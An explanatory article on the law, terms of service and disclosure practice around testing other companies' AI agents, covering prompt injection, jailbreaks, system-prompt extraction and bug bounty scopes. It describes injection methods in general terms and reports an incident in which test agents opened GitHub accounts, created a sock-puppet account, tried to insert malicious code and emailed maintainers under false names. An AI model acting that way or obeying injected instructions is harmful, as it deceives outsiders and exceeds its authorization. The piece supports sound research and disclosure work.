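# Testing AI agents that belong to someone else: permission, law and disclosure

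## What it means to test another company's AI agent

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through tools, such as reading mail, issuing refunds or browsing the web. The language model is the program that produces the text; GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known families. Companies now use agents for research, software engineering and customer service, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People outside those companies test these agents, often without asking permission, by trying to make them break their rules, reveal data or do something they should refuse. A tester here means anyone who probes an agent they neither own nor operate.

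Outsiders have some reason to test companies' AI agents themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. The companies may well test more than they publish, but customers have no way to check.

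### The parts of an agent and who controls them

OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for programmers, counts a system as an agent if it connects to other systems and acts for the user, but not if it only answers questions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. One of its worked examples is a customer-service agent with one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds.

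Suppose a shoe shop puts an agent of that kind on its website. The shop has not trained a model. It pays to use one that an AI company makes. That company is the developer, and the shop is the operator: the company or person that deploys the agent and sets its instructions. (OpenAI's own documents call the shop the "developer", which can trip up anyone who moves between vendors' manuals and writing on AI policy.)

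A customer tells a shop's AI agent that a pair of boots arrived split at the heel. The shop's software sends the model one long text containing the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as an order lookup. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this process until the model replies without requesting a tool. If the model requests a refund and the software issues it, real money moves. The model only produces text, so its effects come from the tools the shop has connected and the accounts under which they run.

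| Part | In the refund agent (invented example) | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that the shop reaches over the internet | The developer, which trains it and can change or withdraw it |
| System prompt | "Refund within 30 days; above $200, ask a person" | The shop; customers usually never see it |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, email | The shop chooses them; a payment company and a mail provider run the systems behind them |
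| Accounts | The shop's login at the payment company; each customer's login at the shop | The shop, the payment company, and customers for their own logins |
| Stored data | Orders, addresses, past chats | The shop holds it, though much of it is about customers |
| Conversation | Messages and uploaded files | The user |

Nobody in the table controls the whole agent. Many operators also assemble the agent on another company's platform. Staufer and colleagues looked at one such platform, HubSpot's Breeze, and called the finished agent a "joint product": the platform's provider cannot foresee every use, and the business that deploys the agent cannot inspect the model's behaviour. Each party also has gaps in what it can see. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI may insert messages that the shop never learns about. OpenAI's *Inside our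 approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as further parts of the system that users interact with, all outside the model.

This split determines who can give a tester permission. Authorization means permission to use a system in a given way, granted by someone entitled to grant it. The shop can let a stranger try to talk its agent out of the 30-day rule, but it has no obvious power to let them probe the payment company's servers or read another customer's orders. Its contract with the developer may also limit what it can let anyone do to the model.

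### Jailbreaks, injections and break-ins

Text from all these parties reaches the model in one stream, so developers train models to rank it by authority. In OpenAI's ranking, the company's own rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Text that comes back from a tool, such as a web page, has no authority unless a higher-ranking party grants it. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking but acknowledges that they do not fully do so. Most attacks on agents exploit this failure by getting the model to treat low-ranking text as high-ranking.

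A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer or operator has told it to refuse. A customer who persuades the shoe shop's agent to write malware has jailbroken it. In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions meant to override the operator's. The same customer might send the agent a fake shop policy and get a refund on two-year-old boots. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in a page, email or file that someone else's agent later reads and obeys. For example, an attacker could hide them in a warranty document that an honest customer uploads, and the agent might then send that customer's address to a stranger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates direct from indirect attacks by the attacker's position. The attacker is the user in a direct attack and a third party in an indirect one, where the user is often the victim.

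The categories of jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. NIST classes jailbreaks as direct attacks but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about these attacks, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The distinction helps a tester work out who has the problem, because a jailbreak mostly reflects how the developer trained the model, while an injection that moves money also reflects what the operator let the agent do without a check.

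A tester uses the same text box as an ordinary customer, and customers also plead, exaggerate and ask twice. Unlike a customer, a tester is trying to get the agent to break its rules. But a customer can find a serious leak by accident. NIST reports that some systems will hand over rows of a database to a user who simply asks, even though the operator meant them only to summarise the data.

Breaking into a server is different because the intruder gets past a barrier, perhaps with a stolen password or by exploiting a mistake in the code. The classic attack most like prompt injection is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Databases treat commands and data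 differently, so programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, without separating commands from data. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy is a program with more power than the person talking to it, who can trick it into using that power on their behalf. The shop's customer, for example, cannot issue refunds, but the agent can. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and recommends that operators concentrate on limiting the damage.

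*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from an older system. Researchers added harmless code from an online game to ransomware, and the Cylance antivirus engine then classed the ransomware as safe. They had tricked the engine into a wrong answer without getting around any access barrier. Using a convincing story to get a refund out of an AI agent looks much the same, which is one reason lawyers argue over how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, applies to prompts. The comparison is weaker for agents with more powerful tools. NIST warns that an attacker can steer an agent's tool calls through conversation until the attacker's own commands run on the operator's database, which has the same effect as a break-in.

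### Who tests, and what they want

Academics want a publishable finding that holds for more than one product. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a typical case from August 2026. A research team recovered the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reported the method to the companies, and afterwards could no longer make it work. The published paper included long extracts.

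Bounty hunters want money and credit, and look hardest where a company pays. They are not always paid for what they find. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that a web page could lead Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid him nothing, saying it had already found the problem itself.

A journalist wants to report something the public ought to know, such as an agent that misstates customers' rights, and may have to publish before the problem is fixed. A campaigner wants the operator to change its conduct, or a regulator to force the change. Campaigners may need hundreds of conversations to show a pattern, such as an agent refusing more refunds to people who write poor English. A competitor may want a weakness to advertise, or the system prompt, which companies can regard as a commercial secret, according to NIST. System prompts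 are often poorly protected. For certain models, researchers extracted more than 60% of them with a small fixed set of questions. A curious customer may only want to see what happens, and usually has no plan for what to do if the test reveals a problem.

All six might type the same sentence, and the operator's logs would show only that sentence. The only clues to motive, if there are any, are how many times the person tries, what they keep, and whom they tell and when. An operator that blocks the account after the third odd message may do so because it can't tell a professor from a thief, not because it is hostile to research.

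### What testers inherit from software security

Software security took decades to settle how outsiders should test systems and report flaws. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a sizeable part of the early internet. The US government responded by funding a centre called CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, which took reports of flaws and passed them to the companies concerned. Some companies did not act on the reports. In the 1990s frustrated researchers began to publish flaws in full on mailing lists, and some companies answered with legal threats. The eventual compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. Permission became more formal over the same period. Companies hired "red teams" to attack their own systems under written rules of engagement.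 Later, many also invited the public to test their systems, through bug bounties (Netscape paid for reports on its browser from 1995) and vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how they may test and report. Each sets a scope, meaning the systems, methods and kinds of flaw that it permits or rewards. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test AI should adopt all of these institutions and practices rather than build their own. It also reports the opposing view that AI needs separate disclosure centres and bounties because it differs too much from other software.

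The usual ways of testing software work less well on agents. Most software bugs recur whenever a tester repeats the same steps, but a language model's output varies, so a message that fails once may work on the next try. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that by his count works 80% of the time, so a tester who tried it once would miss it one time in five. Rarer flaws are much easier to miss. For example, if a trick worked on 1 try in 100, a tester who made 20 tries would have about an 82% chance of never seeing it work.

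Testers repeat their attempts, and the operator pays for them. Willison recounts how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant and try to extract a secret from it. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded, but Irarrázaval had spent $500 on the model and Google had suspended his account because of the volume of email. The result is also weaker evidence of security than it may seem. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of success, all 6,000 would still fail about one time in twenty. The next attacker may also be better than any of the participants.

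Scope rules also assume that someone can list the forbidden methods. A rule can name flooding a server with traffic, but it can't easily cover attacks written in plain English because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase them. Attacking in plain English also takes less training than finding a flaw in a web server. Anyone who can write a persuasive complaint can test a refund agent, including people who have never heard of coordinated disclosure.

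The flaw may be in the model underlying the shop's agent. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied are built on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and NIST notes that a weakness in one model can affect a wide range of applications. If the shoe shop rewrites its system prompt, thousands of other operators may remain exposed, so a tester who told only the shop has told the wrong party, or too few. There may also be no complete fix. Håkon Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days' notice of hidden instructions that copy themselves from one Word document to the next through its Copilot assistant, and at the end of that time no fix covered the full class of attack. Sinha and colleagues cite as a precedent Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that the industry can only patch exploit by exploit, and they suggest longer disclosure timelines and involving more parties. That seems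 right, though a longer timeline also leaves users unknowingly exposed for longer.

The hardest part of adapting traditional testing practice to agents is dealing with people outside the test. A traditional tester could usually keep the damage inside the system under test, but an agent with an email tool can write to people who have no connection with it. This happened in July 2026 to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which was testing models' hacking skills, not a deployed product. Across 122 runs, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst, an agent opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to get malicious code into a real project, created a second account to vouch for the first, and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. The setting was extreme because the institute had disabled the developers' cyber safeguards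 and deliberately given the agents internet access, and it knows of no resulting harm. A shop's refund agent has far less reach, but a tester who gets it to write to a courier or another customer still involves someone who hasn't agreed to the test, and the shop can't agree on that person's behalf.

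## What the terms of service forbid

Testers may have already agreed not to test an AI agent by the time they send it their first message. An agent can be covered by the operator's terms for its website or app, the developer's terms for its model, and the terms of any company whose platform connects the operator and developer. Breaking these terms is a civil matter. Whether it can also be a crime in the US depends on how courts interpret the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

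### Finding the terms that apply

The shoe shop's terms are the easiest to find. Most websites link to their terms at the foot of each page, and some show a further notice when the chat window opens. Identifying the shop's suppliers takes more work. A "powered by" line in the chat window or the list of service providers in the shop's privacy policy may name one, but sometimes neither does. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says a business must tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but it need not mention Anthropic or Claude.

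Some operators do publish their chain of providers. *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2025), a short table from the business-software company Optro, lists Azure OpenAI as the company's provider and links to two sets of Microsoft rules. Azure OpenAI is the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The table has no AI rules of Optro's own, so a customer who wants to know what Optro forbids has to read Microsoft's rules, even though OpenAI made the model.

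The same agent can be covered by different contracts depending on where people use it. OpenAI now lets businesses run "Business Agents" inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn users that other people build these agents, which may rely on outside applications with their own terms. If the shoe shop put its refund agent in ChatGPT, anyone who tested it there would be an OpenAI user, bound by OpenAI's consumer terms. Someone who tests the agent on the shop's website may never have agreed to any terms with OpenAI.

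Each document also incorporates others. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to follow its usage policies, which contain most of the rules on testing. OpenAI has separate consumer terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The texts also change often. Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's took effect eight days later. A tester should save a dated copy of each text on the day of the test.

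Even then, the operator may be working under a different version. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's contract with business customers, which OpenAI replaced in January 2026, tied each customer to the policies in force when it last ordered or renewed. Under a clause like that, the shop may not have to follow the policy on the developer's website, and an outsider can't tell whether it does.

### What four AI companies forbid

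All four big companies whose terms appear below forbid jailbreaking in some form. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", a phrase that was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). Google (2026) includes its clause in its general terms of service, so the clause covers far more than Google's AI products. Microsoft (2025) sets rules for users of its Copilot assistant, while Microsoft's *For Online Services* covers businesses that build on its services and the people who use those services through them.

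| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts and dates | Terms of use, January 1, 2026; usage policies, November 20, 2026 | Usage policy, November 12, 2026 | US terms of service, July 30, 2026 | Copilot terms, October 24, 2025; business terms, undated |
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden, along with unsolicited safety testing | Forbidden; names jailbreaking and prompt injection | Forbidden; also names "adversarial prompting" | Forbidden; also names "prompt-based manipulation" |
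| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, unless the law allows it | No clause in the usage policy | Forbidden if meant to extract proprietary information, unless the law allows it | Forbidden in the business terms |
| Automated querying | No automated extraction of data or output | No automated account creation or coordinated abuse across accounts | No automated access against a site's machine-readable instructions | No bots or scrapers on Copilot |
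| Extracting system prompts | Not named; the ban on discovering "underlying components" might apply | Not named; the ban on soliciting confidential data might apply | Not named; the reverse-engineering clause might apply | Business terms forbid evading restrictions in system prompts, but do not mention reading them |
| Building rivals | No using output to develop competing models | No training AI models on output without authorization | No using AI output to develop machine-learning models | Business terms forbid generating training data for similar AI systems |
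| Room for research | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners | Prior authorization | Google's own testing programs | No exception in the Copilot terms |

The terms are least clear about extracting the system prompt. Most of these clauses protect the AI company's own components, but the shoe shop's system prompt belongs to the shop. To find out whether extracting it is a breach, a tester should check the shop's terms first, especially for a clause on confidential information.

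Google's wording on safeguards is the broadest. Its terms do not define "adversarial prompting", which could cover almost any question asked in the hope of a bad answer. OpenAI expressly allows people to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking" but forbids unsolicited safety testing, and its policy does not define the boundary between the two. If a journalist asks an agent 50 ordinary questions about refunds and counts the wrong answers, that looks like evaluation and bypasses no safeguards. Counting how often the agent agrees to help with fraud looks much more like safety testing.

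The exceptions for research are limited. Anthropic's policy does not prohibit security research on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's authorization to test, or within an authorized bug bounty, but this exception is in a section on using Claude to attack *other* computer systems. The ban on jailbreaking Claude itself is in a later section, which has no such exception and requires authorization from Anthropic. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lets Google make exceptions on scientific grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but does not oblige it to, so a researcher cannot count on one. Google's general terms also allow jailbreaking only within its own testing programs.

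Microsoft also restricts Copilot to personal use. On a strict reading, that bars paid testers from using it for their work, even if they never attempt a jailbreak.

### Whose permission covers what

No one can waive another party's contractual rights. If the shoe shop agrees in writing to a test, it would struggle to sue the tester for carrying it out, but the developer, the payment company and the mail provider have not agreed to anything. Similarly, an invitation from OpenAI to attack its models does not give anyone the right to take free boots from a shop that uses those models. Fernando Irarrázaval's consent to attacks on his own email assistant did not bind Google, which suspended his account.

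Whether an operator can let an outsider jailbreak its agent when the developer forbids jailbreaking depends on whose rule the tester is trying to break. OpenAI forbids circumventing "our safeguards". The 30-day limit on refunds is the shop's rule, so the shop can reasonably claim the right to let someone test it. But the shop can't waive the model's refusal to write malware, because that is OpenAI's safeguard. The ban on "unsolicited" testing makes this a little less clear, because the shop did solicit the test, though OpenAI could answer that it hadn't solicited the test itself.

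Anthropic's wording is more restrictive for the shop. It covers "restrictions, or guardrails established within our products" and specifies that prior authorization must come from Anthropic. The shop could argue that its refund limit is part of its own product, not Anthropic's, but a cautious tester would not rely on that argument.

Microsoft's business terms are harder to interpret. They forbid anyone to try to gain unauthorized access to a service or disrupt it, "including by intentionally evading or disrupting restrictions in Metaprompts". A metaprompt is Microsoft's name for a system prompt, and the terms elsewhere mention products whose metaprompts the customer can configure. The clause may therefore protect the shop's own instructions as well as Microsoft's. But it concerns *unauthorized* access and disruption, and a tester with the shop's consent has some authorization, so it seems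 possible to read the clause as either forbidding or allowing the test.

If the operator guesses wrong, it carries much of the risk. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract makes the problem concrete:

- The customer promised not to permit its end users to bypass OpenAI's safety measures, and was responsible for what they did through its application.
- OpenAI could suspend the customer's access if the customer broke the agreement. For the shoe shop, that could mean losing its whole customer-service agent over one test.
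- Each side was normally protected from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. A customer that broke the restrictions on use lost that protection.
- The customer had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over use that broke the agreement.

The shop's permission is still worth having, because the shop is the party most likely to notice the test and would have no complaint if it had agreed to it. But the tester also needs the developer's written permission for anything that goes beyond the shop's own rules. The shop is better placed than the tester to ask for this permission, because it is the developer's customer.

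### When the terms bind a tester

A company can write that its terms apply to everyone, but a contract still requires agreement. Google applies its terms to anyone who uses its services, signed in or not, and Microsoft does the same for people who use Copilot without logging in. Anthropic goes further and applies its usage policy to the "end users of products or services integrating Claude", which would include a customer using a shoe shop's Claude-based chatbot, even if they had never heard of Anthropic.

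US courts do not automatically accept such declarations. Agreement is easiest to show when the user ticks a box or clicks a button marked "I agree", which lawyers call clickwrap. It is much harder to show with browsewrap, where a site posts its terms behind a link and treats every visitor as having accepted them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that people could find only by scrolling down past the download button. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another held that a visible link on every page was not enough if the site did nothing else to alert customers or obtain their agreement.

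Many websites now put a line under a button, such as "By continuing, you agree to our terms." In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that such terms bind customers who have not read them only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and the customer takes some action that clearly shows agreement. The small grey text in that case failed the test. A chat window with a readable notice beside its "Start chat" button is more likely to pass.

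A careful tester has read the terms and saved a copy, so they can't plead, as the ordinary customer in these cases could, that they never saw them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company had collected data from a website every day, knowing the site's terms. The court held it to those terms although it had never clicked to accept them. Deliberately not reading the terms is a poor answer, since the tester then can't know what they permit and will look evasive later.

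The wording of the terms matters as well as notice. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not forbid a company to collect public data while logged out. The terms covered people's use of the services, and the judge did not count a logged-out visit as use. Google's "signed in or not" wording covers such visits, but Google would still have to show that a passing visitor had agreed to the terms.

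The shop's customer is therefore in a fairly good position with the developer but a weaker one with the shop. If the website never mentions Anthropic, then Anthropic would struggle to show that the customer accepted its usage policy. It can still press the shop to act, or end the shop's access.

### What a breach can cost

Companies usually punish violations by closing the account, which they can do without going to court. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access, or suspend or end it. OpenAI may also delete the account. If a tester keeps research notes and past conversations in the account, losing them may matter more than losing the subscription.

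Users who break the terms can lose access to more than the AI product. On the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google lists prompt injection among the attempts it looks for and warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account. Microsoft reserves the right to revoke access to Copilot, "and potentially all other Services", at its sole discretion and without notice. A freelance researcher who attempts a jailbreak could therefore lose access to their email. Google promises advance warning where reasonably possible, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer some kind of appeal or review.

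Opening a new account after a ban makes matters worse. Anthropic forbids it outright, and also forbids using several accounts to avoid detection.

A lawsuit is less likely, partly because there is often little to sue for. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the other side for its losses. California law, which both OpenAI and Google choose for their US consumer terms, does not allow punitive damages for a breach of contract alone. The attacks that Irarrázaval invited cost him just over 8 cents each in model fees. At that price, 200 uninvited attempts would cost an operator about $17. Staff time to investigate them could easily cost more, and a tester who obtained a real refund would also owe that money.

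An operator might suffer a much larger loss when the tester publishes and customers leave. X, the social network, tried to recover such a loss from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts from the site and published critical reports. X claimed that the group had broken the site's terms and that advertisers had left as a result, costing it tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, holding that X could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by what the group had published. Other courts need not follow this trial judge's decision, but it is encouraging for journalists and campaigners.

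OpenAI's $100 figure and Google's $200 figure are part of caps on what the company owes the user, and neither limits a claim against a tester. OpenAI and Google also require businesses and organizations, though not individual consumers, to cover certain costs if a third party sues over their use of the service. A university or newspaper that runs a test in its own name could fall under those clauses. Microsoft's Copilot terms impose a similar duty on all users, including individuals.

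A company that wants the testing to stop may care more about getting a court order than about money. OpenAI's consumer terms require private arbitration for most disputes but make an exception for court orders against "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. OpenAI could therefore ask a court to stop a tester even if it could prove almost no financial loss.

### Researchers who lost access

Some companies have acted against people who were looking for flaws. One of the clearest documented cases involves an image generator, not an agent. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney would produce close copies of frames from well-known films. In a January 2024 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney had banned Southen without refunding his subscription after he publicized his first results, and had banned him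 again after he opened a new account and reported more.

In September 2024, OpenAI had just released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users. It emailed some of those who tried to extract the reasoning to warn that they could lose access, but stopped short of a ban. Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty for AI flaws at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, received one of these emails. He complained that the warning got in the way of his safety research, Ars Technica reported. OpenAI's current policy expressly forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by circumventing its safeguards.

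*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that companies "often" obstruct safety research through their terms or by suspending people who report flaws. It draws on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which proposes that companies exempt good-faith testers from such penalties. The cases show that suspensions happen, but nobody has published a figure for how many testers lose their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a figure of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this covers every kind of violation and probably includes far more spammers and fraudsters than researchers.

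Even rare suspensions could discourage research if losing an account would end a project. But the companies' filters can't reliably distinguish researchers from attackers. Companies also don't publish how quickly they restore access once a researcher explains what they were doing, which would be more useful to know.

### OpenAI's accusation against the New York Times

The best-known dispute over prompts that break a company's terms arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. It supported its claims with examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from those articles almost word for word.

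In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the Times's case. It alleged that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said that getting those results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, and that the person responsible had exploited a bug with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". It also argued that normal people do not use its products this way.

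The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. It told the court that it had given the model the opening words or sentences of an article and let it continue. It called the hacking claim irrelevant and false.

OpenAI had some basis for complaining that the examples were unrepresentative. A result that appears only after thousands of attempts is weak evidence of what ordinary readers will see, but it can still be good evidence that the model has stored the text, which is what the Times wanted to show. Most people would not call typing the start of an article into a text box hacking.

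The accusation had little effect in court. OpenAI had made it as background in its motion and had not sued the Times for breach of contract, so the judge did not have to decide whether the prompts broke the terms. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the secondary claims but let the main copyright claims go forward. He did not find that the Times had hacked anything. At that stage of a US case, a judge generally takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, which left little room to argue about how the Times had obtained its examples.

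## Where permission has already been given

OpenAI never agreed to the New York Times's prompts, but it does invite outsiders to attack some of its products, as do Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A tester who stays within such an invitation has little to fear from the company that issued it. Working out what the invitation covers is hard, because companies wrote most of their policies with websites and databases in mind.

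### Matching a test to a policy

Testers first have to find the company's disclosure policy, if it has one. They can copy the search that Piao, Li and Woods (2025) used in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* to collect the policies of 264 AI companies. The researchers looked for a security.txt file, a standard file in which a website's owner explains how to report flaws. They also searched HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, which run bug bounties for other companies, and then the open web. Some companies offered only an email address with a few lines of text, which invites reports but doesn't give anyone permission to look for flaws.

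The tester then has to check the system, the method and the kind of flaw against the policy's scope. Suppose the shoe shop's policy covers "our website and app", allows manual testing from the tester's own account, asks for "injection and access flaws" and bans social engineering. The tester wants to know whether a fake shop policy will get the refund agent to break its 30-day rule. The chat window is part of the website, so the system is probably in scope, though the payment company's servers are not. It is less clear whether the method is allowed. Social engineering normally means tricking people, not software, but a shop that wrote the ban before it had an agent might still object to a tester lying to one. "Injection" in an old policy almost certainly means SQL injection, so the shop may never have considered this kind of flaw.

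Permission also comes with conditions. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks testers to create a personal account for testing and, where possible, to include "MSOBB" in its name to mark it as a research account. The label gives Microsoft a clue to motive that most operators' logs lack, although a thief could use it too. Anthropic's disclosure policy, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, limits testers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. Someone testing a refund agent would therefore have to stop after the first wrongful refund.

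If the policy doesn't cover a test, the tester should ask for permission in writing before starting. The request should name the agent, the method, the rough number of attempts and the suspected flaw, so that any permission covers the actual test. Permission needs to come from someone responsible for security, and the tester can't treat a lack of reply as a yes. A yes from the shop's chat agent is weak evidence of permission, because the tester already suspects that people can talk that agent into things.

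### Unpaid or forbidden

Bounty pages list what is "out of scope". The phrase can mean that the company won't pay for a finding, or that nobody may run the test.

Microsoft's list for Copilot contains both kinds. Denial-of-service attacks, which knock a service offline, are forbidden as well as unpaid, because Microsoft separately tells testers to avoid harming the availability of its services. The list also includes attempts to make Copilot reveal its system prompt, but the program page has no rule against these. Microsoft lists them among issues that "typically" earn nothing, and offers to review every submission case by case. This isn't permission, since Copilot's ordinary terms forbid bypassing its safeguards, so a tester who wants to try it should ask first.

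OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems excludes jailbreaking ChatGPT, and its usage policies forbid it, so anyone who does it outside OpenAI's private programs has no permission.

A program can also reward something that the general terms forbid. OpenAI's usage policies forbid bypassing safeguards to get at a model's hidden reasoning, but the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. A tester could therefore lose an account over a prompt that qualifies for a reward. Before relying on such a program, a tester should check that its rules expressly override the general terms.

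### What the main programs pay for

OpenAI pays most for traditional security flaws. In November 2026, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Its safety program pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* breaks down Google's rewards. An undated Effective Altruism Forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will and won't pay for.

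| Program | Who can take part | Top reward | Pays for | Does not pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | The public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent | Safety problems that are not security flaws; these go to the safety program |
| OpenAI, safety | The public, on application | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account bans | Ordinary jailbreaks |
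| OpenAI, biology | Selected applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Jailbreaks on other subjects |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Selected or invited testers who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 | New jailbreaks that work across a set of harmful biology questions | Jailbreaks that work only narrowly |
| Google, AI products | The public | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Harmful actions by its AI products, leaks of users' data | Jailbreaks, invented facts |
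| Microsoft, Copilot | The public | $30,000 | Security flaws that affect customers | Injections that affect only the tester, system prompt leaks, content problems |

OpenAI has separate reward programs for safety and security reports, and its staff can move reports between them. This can affect how much a tester is paid, because the top safety reward is less than a twentieth of the top security reward. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes someone's ChatGPT agent leak their emails, OpenAI lists that kind of hijacking under safety, though a tester might reasonably call it a security flaw. Testers who try it through connected tools must also obey the terms of whoever runs those tools.

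To qualify, a hijacking must work at least half the time. Attacks can be dangerous well below that rate. For example, if 1,000 agents read a page containing an instruction that hijacks one agent in ten, about 100 would be hijacked. The forum post calls the threshold far too high, since a flaw can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. A threshold does spare OpenAI's staff from chasing flukes. The program's detailed rules, as the post quotes them, are also less strict than the announcement, because they accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the tester can show that the result was not a fluke.

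Ten tries are too few to measure the rate reliably. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time and each try is independent. It would have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, and so appearing to qualify. With 100 tries, the chance of reaching 50 successes falls below 3%. An attack that works exactly half the time would have about a 38% chance of falling short in ten tries.

When the forum post appeared, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six reports, and recent payouts averaged $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely reason for so few rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. The author also suggests that too few people know about the program, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why.

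Developers mostly deal with serious jailbreaks in private. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI (2026) turned a later version into an ongoing program in July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since the end of that month only GPT-5.6 has been in scope, with later models to follow. Anthropic also raised its maximum reward, from $15,000 in an early round to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which offered it for jailbreaks that could consistently beat the company's filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons requests.

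Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that could help someone build a biological weapon, but the 2025 agreement with OpenAI required it for every prompt, answer and finding. That would rule out most journalists and any academic who needs to publish. Anthropic also has a bounty program for ordinary security flaws, which it opened to the public on HackerOne in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

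Google's bug bounty program for AI pays up to $20,000 for reports of what the company calls "rogue actions" in its flagship products, up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for phishing and model theft. It also covers attacks such as a calendar invitation from a stranger that makes the recipient's assistant do something the recipient did not intend. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products before it launched the program, but its engineers admitted that the scope "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

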